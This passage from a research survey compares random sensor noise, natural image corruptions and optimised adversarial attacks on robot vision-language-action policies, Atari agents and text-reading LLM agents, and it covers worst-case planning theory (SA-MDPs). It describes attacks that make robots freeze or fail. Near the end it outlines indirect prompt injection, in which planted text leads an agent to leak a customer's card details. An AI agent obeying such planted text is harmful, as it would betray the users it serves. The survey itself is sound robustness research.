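| 4 brightness levels | 25.2% | 90.7% |
| 8 brightness levels | 23.9% | 100% |

Random noise had no clear effect at any of these budgets. The aimed noise would probably have done more harm at the lower budgets if the adversary had taken more gradient steps. Zhang, Tao and colleagues allowed two steps for a budget of 2 levels, four steps for 4 levels and eight steps for 8 levels. When they allowed six steps with a budget of 4 levels, the robot failed every time.

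These results fit the square-root argument. OpenVLA receives a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, or 150,528 values, which gives a ratio of 388 if all the weights are equal. The network is not linear, so the actual ratio may differ, and the experiment did not measure it because the random noise was not strong enough to cause failures.

In *FreezeVLA*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for images that make a robot stop moving and ignore its instructions. They allowed a change of 4 brightness levels and tested three VLAs.

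| Noise | SpatialVLA | OpenVLA | π₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0% | 8.3% | 0% |
| Gradient attack for one instruction | 20.1% | 17.0% | 2.5% |
| Strongest attack | 73.3% | 95.4% | 59.8% |

The adversary could not see the user's instruction. The simpler attack prepared an image for one instruction, and the image often failed when the user gave a different one. On π₀, this attack was hardly better than random noise. The strongest attack prepared each image for many instructions, including rewordings that made the robot harder to stop.

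This comparison favours aimed noise because it counts only failures where the robot freezes, and random noise could spoil a task in many other ways. The *ADVLA* experiment counted every failed task, so it better measures the total harm.

The gap between random and aimed noise is smaller for patches, which cover a limited area of the image but can change that area completely. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) reports that a patch of random noise raised OpenVLA's average failure rate from about 25% to 47%, while an optimised patch raised it to nearly 100%. Unlike faint noise over the whole image, even a random patch can hide objects or distract the network.

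World-action models, a newer kind of robot policy, predict future images as well as actions. *BadWAM* (2026) tested such models with uniform random noise and with noise optimised to change their actions. With the same limit on the change to each pixel, the optimised noise consistently reduced task success more than the random noise did.

### Few inputs, large noise and poor information

With only a few inputs, random noise has a fair chance of pointing in a harmful direction. Ford and colleagues calculate that in three dimensions, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 is typically 0.17 long. The nearest error in their example is 0.23 away, so an aimed change would have to be longer than the typical random change to reach it.

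*Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng, 2026) tested agents with four inputs on CartPole, a task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. Five trained agents averaged the maximum score of 500 without noise and 291 with random noise. They averaged 300 under an attack that tried 32 altered readings at each step and chose the one leading to the action with the lowest estimated value, and also 300 against a separate learned adversary. Scores varied widely among the five agents.

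A perfect adversary does at least as much harm as random noise within the same budget, because it could choose the same readings or more harmful ones. The CartPole result therefore means either that random noise was already close to the worst case or that neither attack was very good. The test does not show which explanation is correct.

Few inputs do not always make an agent safe from aimed noise. Venkatesh and colleagues also trained agents to cross a square area to a reward while avoiding bombs. These agents received only two numbers, their horizontal and vertical positions, and the adversary could change each by up to half the length of a step. The average returns were as follows:

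| Condition | Return |
|---|---|
| No noise | 4.08 |
| Random noise | 4.34 |
| Gradient attack on the preferred action | 4.06 |
| Search for the most damaging action | −20.75 |

The square-root argument gives a ratio of only 1.4 for two inputs. The gradient attack changed the preferred action in 28% of the states the agents visited, but the replacement actions were mostly harmless. The search did much more harm because it compared the values of the actions that different readings would lead to.

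Large random noise can also do nearly as much harm as an attack. *When Alignment Fails* (2025) tested a VLA with strong image noise. The robot failed in 48% of trials with Gaussian noise, 83% with speckle noise, which varies with the brightness of each pixel, and 85% with salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white. An optimised patch on the robot's arm caused failure in every trial. Because a failure rate cannot exceed 100%, the patch's rate could be at most 15 percentage points higher than that of salt-and-pepper noise. The tests also did not hold the patch and the noise to a common size limit, so they do not compare aimed and random noise of the same size.

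Whether noise counts as large depends on the agent. Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied teams of six agents that together control a simulated robot hand. They changed each value in three agents' observations by up to 0.06 and measured a safety cost, which rises when the team breaks the task's safety limits.

| Training method | No noise | Random noise | Aimed noise |
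|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO-Lag | 0.0 | 0.0 | 21.4 |
| MACPO | 66.1 | 128.8 | 129.8 |

Only aimed noise caused any safety cost for the team trained with MAPPO-Lag. For the team trained with MACPO, random noise did as much harm as aimed noise; the small difference in the table is far below the variation between episodes. The MACPO team already had a high safety cost without noise, so it may have been so close to its limits that almost any error took it past them. Random noise also reduced its task reward from 526 to 497, while the reward under aimed noise was 538, so an operator watching only the task reward would have been more likely to notice the random noise.

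Aimed noise loses its advantage if the adversary knows too little about the network. *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (2026) describes attacks computed on PaliGemma, the vision-language model from which the robot policy π₀.₅ was developed. Against π₀.₅ itself, these attacks succeeded about as often as random noise. The researchers say this is because training π₀.₅ changed a large part of the original network and because π₀.₅ produces its movements in several steps that smooth out the effect of the altered image. In terms of the linear calculation, the adversary probably guessed the direction of each change correctly little more than half the time.

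An attacker who knows the task can sometimes do without knowledge of the network. Andam and colleagues attacked teams of agents that have to cooperate, for example by lifting food together or shooting at the same enemy. One of their attacks cannot read the agents' observations and uses no information about their policies. It adds a different pattern of positive and negative changes to each agent's observations. The patterns are uncorrelated, which is meant to make the agents disagree about where things are. In the food-collecting and warehouse tasks, this attack did more harm than the best of several kinds of random noise. In three of the six StarCraft combat tasks, it was not clearly more harmful than random noise.

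## Natural errors that do as much harm as attacks

An unintentional error can push many inputs in a harmful direction. When a lamp comes on or someone bumps a camera, thousands of pixels change together, so their effects on the agent's decision may add up much as they do in an attack.

In the earlier Atari calculation, "up" scored 0.2 higher than "down", and each of 7,056 pixels changed this lead by 0.01 per unit of brightness. Suppose brightening favours "down" for 60% of the pixels and "up" for the rest. If every pixel becomes brighter by ε, the opposing effects mostly cancel, but 1,411 more pixels favour "down" than "up". The lead therefore falls by 14.1ε. For changes of the same size, this is 17 times the typical effect of independent noise and a fifth of the effect of an adversarial change.

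| Change to every pixel | Effect on the lead | Size needed to change the action |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, in random directions | typically 0.84ε | about 61 brightness levels |
| Whole picture brighter | 14.1ε | 3.6 brightness levels |
| Aimed | 70.56ε | 0.7 brightness levels |

A structured error can also be harmless. With an even split, brightening the whole picture would leave the lead unchanged, and in the 60–40 case, darkening it strengthens the preference for "up". The harm depends on the network. If a network was trained only on pictures of one brightness, nothing in its training pushed it towards an even split.

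A bumped camera changes fewer pixels than a lamp does, but it can change each one much more. If the ball in the earlier example is a two-by-two-pixel square, shifting the picture by one pixel changes four pixels by 0.6, or 153 brightness levels, far beyond the usual attack budgets. The camera also stays in its new position, so averaging several frames does not help.

### Rotated and blurred Atari games

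*Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (Korkmaz, 2023) compared how changes of this kind and a computed attack affect DQN agents with ordinary training in five Atari games. The attack, which Carlini and Wagner developed for image classifiers, looks for the smallest change to the picture that alters the agent's preferred action. It requires access to the network and a new calculation for every frame.

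The six natural changes need neither. Korkmaz chose one setting of each change per game and applied it to every frame:

- **Brightness and contrast:** multiply each pixel by one constant and add another.
- **Blur:** replace each pixel with the median of the 3 × 3 or 5 × 5 pixels around it.
- **Rotation:** turn the picture by 1.4 to 5 degrees.
- **Shift:** move it by one or two pixels, in one direction or both.
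- **Compression:** add the artefacts that appear when an image format discards fine detail.
- **Perspective:** distort the picture so that its corners move by at most 1 to 3 pixels.

The measure of harm is called the impact:

impact = (normal score − score with the change) / (normal score − lowest score for the game)

An impact of 0 means the agent lost no points, and 1 means it fell to the lowest score. The table gives averages over ten runs for four of the games.

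| Change | BankHeist | JamesBond | Pong | Riverraid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computed attack | 0.982 | 0.451 | 0.995 | 0.928 |
| Brightness and contrast | 0.966 | 0.913 | 1.000 | 0.951 |
| Blur | 0.979 | 0.635 | 1.000 | 0.946 |
| Rotation | 0.997 | 0.635 | 0.990 | 0.942 |
| Shift | 0.985 | 0.865 | 1.000 | 0.935 |
| Compression | 0.980 | 0.884 | 0.962 | 0.803 |
| Perspective | 0.998 | 0.865 | 0.996 | 0.968 |

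In the fifth game, TimePilot, the agent scored 4,090 points under the attack and between 3,150 and 3,980 under the natural changes, though these differences are mostly within the margin of error.

The BankHeist agent lost almost all of its reward when the picture was rotated by 1.4 degrees. In an 84 × 84 pixel picture, this rotation about the centre moves the middle of each side by about one pixel. The Pong picture was rotated by 3 degrees, which moves objects at the left and right edges by about two pixels, up on one side and down on the other. The paddles are near those edges, so the agent sees its paddle in slightly the wrong position relative to the ball.

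Shifting the picture moves the ball and both paddles together, so the right action stays the same. Yet the Pong agent lost every point when the picture moved two pixels one way and one pixel the other. It had apparently learned to respond to exact positions on the screen.

### Limits of the Atari comparison

These results do not show that natural errors are as harmful as the worst an adversary could do. The Carlini–Wagner attack is designed to make the smallest change to the observation that switches the agent's action, even if the new action is nearly as good. This may explain why its impact in JamesBond was only 0.451. An adversary who steered the agent towards damaging actions could probably have done more harm there.

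In the other three games in the table, the attack already brought the agent close to the lowest possible score, so nothing could lower it much further. In BankHeist, the impacts of 0.982 and 0.997 correspond to scores of 15 and 2, for an agent that normally scores several hundred.

The settings also differ from game to game. The rotation was 1.4 degrees in BankHeist, 1.8 in Riverraid and 5 in TimePilot. Korkmaz gives no rule for choosing the settings, and they look as if they were picked for their effect. Trying several angles and keeping one that lowers the score is itself a simple black-box attack. Measuring how often a bumped camera would ruin an agent's play would require testing angles drawn at random. At least one agent, Sun and colleagues' defended Freeway agent, still played fairly well with its picture rotated by one degree.

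Measuring the size of a change is also difficult. Korkmaz used perceptual similarity, which compares two pictures by the activity they cause inside an image-recognition network. The distance is meant to match how different the pictures look to a person. By this measure, the natural change was smaller than the attack in 27 of the 30 comparisons. In JamesBond, the distance was 0.262 for the attack and 0.028 for the rotation.

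The ranking would be very different under the ℓ∞ norm. In BankHeist, the brightness change turns a pixel value of 100 into 160. In Riverraid, it multiplies each value by 2.4 and subtracts 275, which turns every pixel darker than 115 black. A player would surely notice this, yet the change's perceptual distance, 0.215, is below the attack's 0.271. The perceptual measure comes from networks trained on photographs, so it may not accurately reflect how different two Atari screens look.

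The comparison therefore supports the narrower conclusion that simple changes, chosen without access to the network, can make an ordinary Atari agent lose nearly all its points. An ℓ∞ test with a small budget would never include these changes. Their size under that norm matters little to an engineer, because a loose camera mount can change the image by more than the budget allows.

### Robots that work from camera images

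An Atari emulator draws every frame in exactly the same way, which may be why an agent trained on it cannot cope with a tilted picture. Vision-language-action models (VLAs), which control robots, learn from more varied images, but natural errors can make them fail completely too.

Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *StableVLA*, tested several VLAs on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm moves household objects. They altered the camera images with up to 19 kinds of error from a standard library, using grades 3 to 5 on its scale of 1 to 5. With unaltered images, OpenVLA completed 55.5% to 80.0% of attempts, depending on the group of tasks. With Gaussian, defocus or motion blur at grade 3, it completed at most 2.4% in any group. Blur therefore did almost as much harm as the aimed noise of 8 brightness levels in the *ADVLA* experiment, although blur can change pixels by far more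 than 8 levels.

The errors did less harm to a newer model, π₀.₅. The table gives its success rate on the tasks that test spatial relations. Without errors, the model succeeded in 98.4% of attempts at these tasks.

| Error | Grade 3 | Grade 4 | Grade 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian pixel noise | 98.4% | 92.0% | 29.8% |
| Defocus blur | 43.2% | 17.6% | 6.8% |
| Motion blur | 81.6% | 38.4% | 10.8% |
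| Fog | 96.8% | 92.0% | 81.0% |
| Brightness | 98.2% | 98.2% | 98.0% |
| JPEG compression | 96.0% | 97.2% | 96.8% |

At grade 3, independent pixel noise did no harm, while defocus blur more than halved the success rate. Brightness changes had no effect at any grade, even though they alter all the pixels together. π₀.₅ had probably learned from images in many kinds of light, which would correspond to the even split in the linear example.

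It would be wrong to conclude that blur is generally worse than pixel noise. The grades come from work on image classifiers, and grade 3 of one error is not the same size as grade 3 of another. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RobustVLA*, chose other settings for the same simulated benchmark and got the opposite order. Their table covers an ordinary π₀, the predecessor of π₀.₅, and a version that they retrained with many kinds of error:

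| Error | Setting | Ordinary π₀ | Retrained π₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 96.0% | 95.5% |
| Gaussian pixel noise | standard deviation of 70 brightness levels | 51.4% | 93.8% |
| Dead pixels | 10% of pixels black or white | 20.8% | 93.8% |
| Blur | standard deviation of 1 pixel | 93.7% | 95.5% |
| Colour changes | factor of up to 0.4 | 61.7% | 69.5% |
| Rotation | up to 20 degrees | 73.3% | 94.4% |
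| Shift | up to 15% of the picture | 74.6% | 92.7% |

The pixel noise did more harm than the blur here because the noise was very strong and the blur was mild. π₀ still succeeded in nearly three quarters of its attempts under rotations of up to 20 degrees, far larger than the 1.4 degrees that ruined the BankHeist agent's performance.

The dead pixels did much more harm than the Gaussian noise, although the linear calculation predicts less. It predicts less because the dead pixels are independent of each other and the typical error for a mid-grey pixel is about 40 brightness levels, smaller than the Gaussian noise. Real networks are not linear, and isolated black and white dots may activate their detectors for edges and corners. The rule that independent noise cancels is a reasonable guide for faint noise, but not for noise this strong.

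The retrained π₀ succeeded in 93.8% of attempts with a tenth of its pixels dead, so the pictures still contained nearly all the information the task required. The ordinary π₀ failed because it could not use that information, rather than because the dead pixels had removed it.

Fu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by changing a network's design. They traced much of the harm to the projector, the part of a VLA that passes image features to the language model. Their new projector measures how features vary together across the picture and suppresses those that vary on their own, as noise tends to. They did not train it on any of the test errors. On tasks that vary the object to be moved, their model succeeded 70.2% of the time at grade 5, compared with 29.3% for a model of the same size with the usual projector.

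They also tested π₀.₅ on a real two-armed robot with four tasks, such as pouring water and packing a doll into a box. For two of the errors, they altered the camera images by computer. For the other two, they smeared oil on the lens or put a plastic cover over it. Averaged over the tasks, the success rates were:

| Condition | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No error | 82.5% |
| Oil on the lens | 62.5% |
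| Defocus blur, grades 3 to 5 | 57% |
| Plastic cover | 52.5% |
| Gaussian pixel noise, grades 2 to 4 | 21% |

Pixel noise was the most harmful error here, even though the team used lower grades for it than for blur because stronger noise made every model fail. Each rate comes from only ten trials per task and setting, but the gap between noise and the other errors is large and appeared in all four tasks. The simulation results would have led an engineer to worry about focus first.

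### Seven policies and 22 disturbances

The widest comparison so far is *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, November 2026), which tested seven VLAs on 40 LIBERO tasks with 22 disturbances, each at three strengths. Seventeen of the disturbances affect the images, instructions or joint and gripper readings that the policy receives. The other five alter the robot's actions or the scene. Each model made 13,200 attempts with a disturbance and 200 without.

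Disturbances reduced the models' success rates from between 79% and 97% of attempts to between 40% and 63%. Chen and colleagues also report that each model retained between 50% and 65% of its undisturbed success rate.

Covering part of the image did the most harm. The mask covered 10%, 20% or 40% of the image, and the models retained 33% of their success on average. Better use of the image may not be enough, because the robot cannot see an object behind the mask. Remembering earlier frames would help only if the object had been visible in them.

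Other errors affected some models much more than others. The strongest motion blur, which smears the picture over 15 pixels, reduced π₀.₅'s success rate from 97% to 0.5%. A model called TBD-VLA still succeeded in 64.5% of attempts with the same blur, close to its 65.5% with the mildest blur. A test on one model is therefore weak evidence of how the same camera fault would affect another.

The overall losses are probably overstated. Barely visible JPEG compression, at quality 90, lowered π₀.₅ from 97.0% to 74.5%, yet Fu and colleagues found that much heavier compression lowered the same model's score by at most 4 percentage points. In *LIBERO-MOR*, faint pixel noise and a slight change in lighting also left π₀.₅ at 74%. Because such small and different errors caused about the same loss, part of it may come from something else the disturbed runs share. It is therefore safer to compare disturbances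 with each other than with the undisturbed runs.

### Wrong readings of the robot's own position

Noise in the gripper's reported position and orientation was the second most harmful disturbance in *LIBERO-MOR*, leaving the models with 39% of their success on average. Chen and colleagues used random errors with a standard deviation of 1, 3 or 5 centimetres in position and 5, 10 or 15 degrees in orientation. A pose has only a few numbers, so random errors barely cancel out, and an error of 5 centimetres is enough to make the gripper miss a mug.

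For some models, wrong readings were worse than none. In another test, zeros replaced all the readings of the robot's joints and gripper.

| Model | No disturbance | Readings replaced by zeros | Strongest gripper-pose noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| π₀.₅ | 97.0% | 70.5% | 31.0% |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 95.0% | 64.5% | 16.5% |
| UniVLA | 79.0% | 55.0% | 11.0% |
| TBD-VLA | 95.5% | 0.5% | 32.5% |

The first three models could evidently do much of their task from camera images alone. Perhaps a row of zeros had no effect on their actions, but a plausible position that was 5 centimetres off did. TBD-VLA failed without the sensor readings. An engineer who wants a robot to switch off a doubtful sensor would need to know whether its model can work without that sensor's readings.

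In *Robust Gymnasium*, Gu and colleagues found similar sensitivity in reinforcement learning agents that receive sensor values instead of images. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.15 quickly lowered the return of a simulated running robot, especially when the agent had not encountered the noise in training.

Another experiment used a language model as the adversary. The model received a description of the task, the current state and the reward, and produced a false state for a four-legged robot. This did more harm than uniform random noise from the same range, 0.2 to 0.8, even though that noise already included a large bias. Because it was always positive, it amounted to a constant bias of 0.5 plus a random part with a standard deviation of 0.17.

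### Agents that read text

A VLA also receives its instructions as text, and errors in that text can be just as damaging. When Chen and colleagues added one distracting clause to the original instruction, the success rate of OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA, fell from 92.5% to 0.5%. With heavy misspelling, where each character had a 24% chance of being altered, the success rate was still 58%. The extra clause affected five of the other six models about as much as other mild disturbances did.

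An agent built on a language model may receive nearly all its observations as text. Such an agent might change a customer's flight by writing to the customer and calling an airline's booking system. The true state includes which seats are free, and the observation is the system's reply. If the reply wrongly lists a flight as full, the agent may book a worse one. No norm like those used for pixels measures the size of this error, because changing one word can reverse a reply's meaning and adding several paragraphs may not affect it.

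Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentNoiseBench*, studied records of real conversations between users and agents to find common, costly errors. They sorted these into two groups:

| Source | Types of noise |
|---|---|
| User | Ambiguous requests, contradictions, irrelevant details, changes of topic, questions that test the limits of the agent's knowledge |
| Tools | Failed calls, incomplete replies, wrong facts, misleading content, too much irrelevant content |

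A language model then added such noise to existing test tasks. The researchers repeatedly revised its instructions to make the noise as harmful as possible to one agent, OpenAI's o3, while keeping the tasks solvable. They then used the final instructions, unchanged, for every agent. The table shows average success rates over 25 model configurations, including some models both with and without extended reasoning.

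| Tasks | No added noise | User noise | Tool noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (conversations with tools) | 64% | 56% | 42% |
| VitaBench (conversations with tools) | 41% | 33% | 32% |
| Search questions | 36% | not tested | 29% |

On τ²-bench, tool noise reduced the agents' success by about a third, nearly three times as much as user noise did. One possible explanation is that an agent can ask a user to clarify an ambiguous request but may have no reason to doubt a tool's reply. Wang and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the simulated users were variable and hard to control.

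Qwen3-Max with extended reasoning had the highest success rate without noise, but tool noise cut it from 87% to 56%. GPT-5.2 fell less, from 81% to 61%, which left it ahead of Qwen3-Max. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier.

This noise is only partly natural. Its types come from real use, but the search for harmful wording resembles an attack computed on a substitute network and then used on other targets. Ordinary tool faults would probably do less harm, because nobody selects them for their effect. The wording also worked on models other than o3, whose success on τ²-bench fell from 70% to 57% under tool noise, a smaller drop than the average.

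Keeping the tasks solvable rules out failures that no agent could have avoided, but the remaining failures are not necessarily mistakes. If the booking system wrongly reports that a flight is full but would answer a second query correctly, the task is solvable. Even so, an agent that has always received correct replies may be right not to spend time checking each one.

In indirect prompt injection, the deliberate counterpart of tool noise, an attacker plants text where the agent will read it, such as on a web page or in an email. A faulty tool might return the wrong price, but an attacker can instruct the agent to send the customer's card details to a stranger. The attacker chooses the harmful action, as in a targeted attack on images, and can word the text to look like a genuine instruction. The agent might also book the right flight while leaking the card details, so a test that checks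 only the booking would count the attempt as a success. The success rates in *AgentNoiseBench* therefore don't estimate the harm that planted text could do.

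## The best action under random noise and under worst-case noise

An attacker can adapt a false message or reading to the agent receiving it, whereas a faulty sensor errs the same way whatever the agent's policy. If the agent knows how often a sensor errs, it can choose the action with the highest average return. Against an attacker, it has no fixed probabilities to average over, so it may have to plan for the worst case. The two approaches can lead to different actions for the same reading.

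### One choice, two answers

Suppose a car's position reading puts it on a safe line beside a wall. The car can take a shortcut for a reward of 10, but if it is actually more than 1 metre off the line towards the wall, it will crash and receive −100. A detour always gives a reward of 5. The car has no other information about its position.

If the sensor has Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, a crash requires an error of more than two standard deviations in one direction, which has a probability of 2.3%. The shortcut is then worth 0.977 × 10 − 0.023 × 100 ≈ 7.5 on average, so the car should take it. With a standard deviation of 0.7 metres, the probability of a crash rises to 7.7% and the shortcut is worth only about 1.6, so the detour is better. The two routes are equally good when the standard deviation is about 0.59 metres.

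Now suppose an adversary can shift the reading by up to 1.5 metres. The car could be anywhere within 1.5 metres of the line, including places where the shortcut ends in a crash. The worst outcome is −100 for the shortcut and 5 for the detour, so a car that plans for the worst case takes the detour, however high the shortcut's average reward is.

| Error in the reading | Value of the shortcut | Better choice |
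|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, standard deviation 0.5 m | 7.5 on average | Shortcut |
| Gaussian, standard deviation 0.7 m | 1.6 on average | Detour |
| Adversary, up to 0.9 m | 10 at worst | Shortcut |
| Adversary, up to 1.5 m | −100 at worst | Detour |

Planning for the worst case does not always make the car more cautious. An adversary limited to 0.9 metres cannot hide a dangerous position, so the shortcut always yields 10. Its worst-case value drops from 10 to −100 as soon as the adversary's limit exceeds 1 metre, while its average value falls gradually as Gaussian noise grows.

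### Choosing from a belief

With random noise of known probabilities, the agent faces a POMDP. It updates its belief by Bayes' rule after each reading, as a Kalman filter does, and chooses the action with the highest expected return under that belief. If b(s) is the probability it assigns to state s, the value of a belief satisfies

V(b) = maxₐ [Σₛ b(s)R(s,a) + γ Σₒ P(o|b,a) V(b′)],

where R(s,a) is the average reward for action a in state s, and b′ is the updated belief after action a and observation o. The belief contains everything in the agent's history that matters for its choice, so two histories that lead to the same belief call for the same action.

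The second term accounts for what the agent will learn. Suppose the car with the 0.7-metre sensor can wait for a second, independent reading. Its best estimate is then halfway between the two readings, with a standard deviation of 0.49 metres. The shortcut becomes the better choice if this estimate is less than 0.16 metres off the line towards the wall, which happens about 63% of the time. Over all possible second readings, the car's reward averages about 7.4 instead of 5, so it should wait if waiting reduces the reward by less than 2.4.

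The same wait may gain nothing against an adversary, who can report the safe line both times.

### Planning against an adversary

In an SA-MDP, the agent chooses a policy π and the adversary responds with the most harmful ν, its rule for choosing observations. The agent therefore looks for the policy with the highest worst-case value:

max over π of min over ν of V(s).

Zhang and colleagues call a policy optimal if it achieves this maximum in every state. They use the three-state task described earlier to show that such a policy may not exist. In that task, A1 (staying) earns a reward of 1 in S2 and S3, and A2 (moving on) earns a reward of 1 in S1. The adversary can report any state as any other.

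The table gives worst-case returns. The first four rows follow Zhang and colleagues, and the last comes from solving the same equations for a different probability.

| Policy | From S1 | From S2 | From S3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded action for the reported state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always A1 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always A2 | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| A1 or A2 by coin toss | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| A1 with probability 0.9, whatever the reading | 60.7 | 65.9 | 63.4 |

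Eight deterministic policies use only the current reading. Six of them use both actions, so the adversary can always find a reading that leads to the wrong one, and the agent earns nothing. The other two always choose A1 or always choose A2. For an agent that starts in S1, choosing by coin toss is better than all eight, because the adversary knows the policy but cannot influence the coin.

Zhang and colleagues show in Theorem 3 that in some SA-MDPs, a randomised policy exists that no deterministic policy can match in every state. In an ordinary MDP, some deterministic policy is always at least as good. In the three-state example, choosing A1 nine times out of ten earns more in every state than choosing by a fair coin toss.

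Their Theorem 4 states that among policies that use only the current reading, including randomised ones, there may be none that is best in every state. In this task, a best policy would have to earn 100 from S2, because always choosing A1 earns that much. The adversary can produce any reading in S2, so the policy would have to choose A1 after every reading. It would then never leave S1 and would earn 0 there, which is less than a policy that chooses by coin toss earns.

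The best policy therefore depends on where the agent is likely to start. If it always starts in S1, the best of these policies chooses A1 with a probability of about 0.9. If all three starting states are equally likely, always choosing A1 is better, with an average of 66.7 compared with 63.3.

Han, Su and colleagues (2022), in *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?*, found the same conflict between states in teams where each agent has its own adversary. They resolved it by looking for the policy with the highest worst-case average over the starting states, and proved that such a policy exists whenever there are finitely many states and actions.

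### Can a POMDP represent an adversary?

Zhang and colleagues introduced the SA-MDP because they thought the observation probabilities of a POMDP could not capture the worst case. But a follow-up by some of the same researchers, *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, proves that an SA-MDP with a fixed adversary is a POMDP in which the adversary's rule ν(o|s) replaces the sensor's error probabilities.

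Both statements are correct, because they concern different adversaries. In the three-state task, one adversary reduces what the ordinary policy earns to 0 by reporting S1 as S2, and both S2 and S3 as S1. If the agent knows the adversary will keep to this rule, it can decode the readings. It then earns 100 from every state by taking A2 when it reads S2 and A1 when it reads S1.

An adversary that learns of the new policy will change its rule. If it now reports S1 and S2 truthfully and S3 as S2, the agent takes the wrong action every time and earns 0 again. The agent could decode this rule too, and the adversary could then change it again. The agent faces a different POMDP each time the rule changes, so no single POMDP describes the whole contest.

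An agent that does not know the adversary's rule can still use a POMDP if it can assign a probability to each possible rule, because it can treat the rule as a hidden part of the state. A POMDP fails only when the adversary's choice depends on the agent's policy. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* therefore describes the SA-MDP as a kind of robust POMDP, in which one policy has to work under a set of observation probabilities.

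Natural error can call for a similar approach, since engineers rarely know a sensor's error probabilities exactly. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) calculates how far the real probabilities can depart from the assumed ones before a policy loses more than a chosen amount of value. In one version of the problem, the departure depends only on the state and action, while in the other it can also depend on what has happened so far, as it might if the sensing software adapts to its surroundings. Allowing this dependence can only lower the worst-case value, so the guarantee is more conservative.

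### What memory adds

An agent with a memory can compare readings. Suppose the car is standing still and the adversary can shift each reading by up to 1.5 metres. If the first reading is on the safe line, the car is within 1.5 metres of it. If the next reading is 0.8 metres off the line, away from the wall, the car can be at most 0.7 metres off the line towards the wall, so the shortcut is safe. The adversary can avoid revealing this by repeating the first reading, but having to stay consistent limits its choices.

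Memory also helps an agent use what it knows about its starting state. In the three-state task, an agent that knows it starts in S1 can take A2 once and A1 from then on, which only requires remembering whether it has taken its first step. It earns 100 whatever the adversary reports, while a policy without memory earns at most about 61.

Zhang and colleagues' theorem left open whether a policy with memory could be best in every state. Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026), in *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs*, proved that it sometimes cannot, using the same three-state task. Consider an agent that does not know its starting state:

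1. To earn anything from S1 when the readings are correct, it must at some point respond to a run of "S1" readings by taking A2.
2. If it starts in S3 instead, the adversary can produce the same run of readings.
3. The agent then takes A2 in S3 and loses reward, so it earns less than the 100 that always choosing A1 would have earned from there.

A best policy with memory exists once the probabilities of the starting states are fixed. Kaplowitz and colleagues also proved that this policy forms part of a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can gain by changing only its own.

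They computed approximate equilibria for a short version of the Atari game Freeway, with 12 decisions of 30 frames each. In the standard game, a fixed sequence of actions was optimal, so the agent could ignore its observations and the adversary had no effect. They therefore started the game in one of two equally likely states that the adversary could make look alike. The agent's value was 0.857 without an adversary. With one, it was 0.759 when neither side had a memory and 0.817 when both did, so memory recovered more than half of the loss.

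Giving both the agent and the adversary a memory can also hurt the agent. In a small game designed by Kaplowitz and colleagues, the agent's first action affects which state comes next, and the adversary may then report that state as one of its neighbours. An adversary with a memory can lie differently depending on the first action. The agent's value was 0.25 when neither side had a memory and 0 when both did. The loss comes from the adversary's memory, since the agent could always ignore its own.

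Finding the best policy takes a lot of computation. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that when an adversary can alter observations, finding even an approximately optimal defence is NP-hard in general, so no known method stays fast on every problem as problems grow. Kaplowitz and colleagues' program took 37 minutes to solve a random game with ten steps and 3.1 million states, and every two additional steps multiplied the time by 20 to 30.

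For larger tasks, researchers train a neural network with a memory, but it has to learn how to use that memory against an adversary. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, memory made little difference to simulated robots with ordinary training. Under the strongest attack, the one-legged hopper's return was 784 with memory and 636 without, while HalfCheetah did slightly worse with memory. When the agents trained against a learned adversary, those with memory did better on all four robots. The two-legged walker's return under the strongest attack was then 3,219 with memory and 2,213 without.

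### Is worst-case planning too cautious?

Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2024) argue in *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL* that planning for the worst case tends to be overly conservative, so agents do poorly when nobody is attacking them. How true this is depends on what the worst case includes.

Suppose the car is on the safe line on 98% of trips and 1.5 metres closer to the wall on the other 2%, and an adversary can make each position look like the other. A rule that considers the worst possible position always takes the detour and earns 5. But the adversary changes only the reading, not how often the car is near the wall, so always taking the shortcut earns 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 100 = 7.8 on average, whatever the adversary reports. If the car's designers know these percentages, the best plan against the worst adversary is to take the shortcut. The first rule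 is more cautious because it also assumes the worst about the car's position. If the car were near the wall on more than about 4.5% of trips, the detour would be better under both rules.

Belaire and colleagues' method also weighs the possible true states instead of considering only the worst one. They define the adversarial counterfactual error as

V(o) − U(b),

where V(o) is the return the agent would expect if its observation o were correct and nobody interfered, and U(b) is the return it would expect given its belief b about the true state. Training rewards a high return and penalises an approximation of this error, with an adjustable weight on the penalty.

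The belief depends on what an attacker would be likely to do. In the version that performed best, called A3B, each candidate state s within the attack budget gets a score:

score(s) = (change in the agent's action probabilities if s appears as o) / (change under a strong attack from s).

A score near 1 means that an attacker in state s would have good reason to show the agent the observation o, while a score near 0 means that the attacker could have done more harm with another observation. The belief in s is proportional to e raised to the power of the score.

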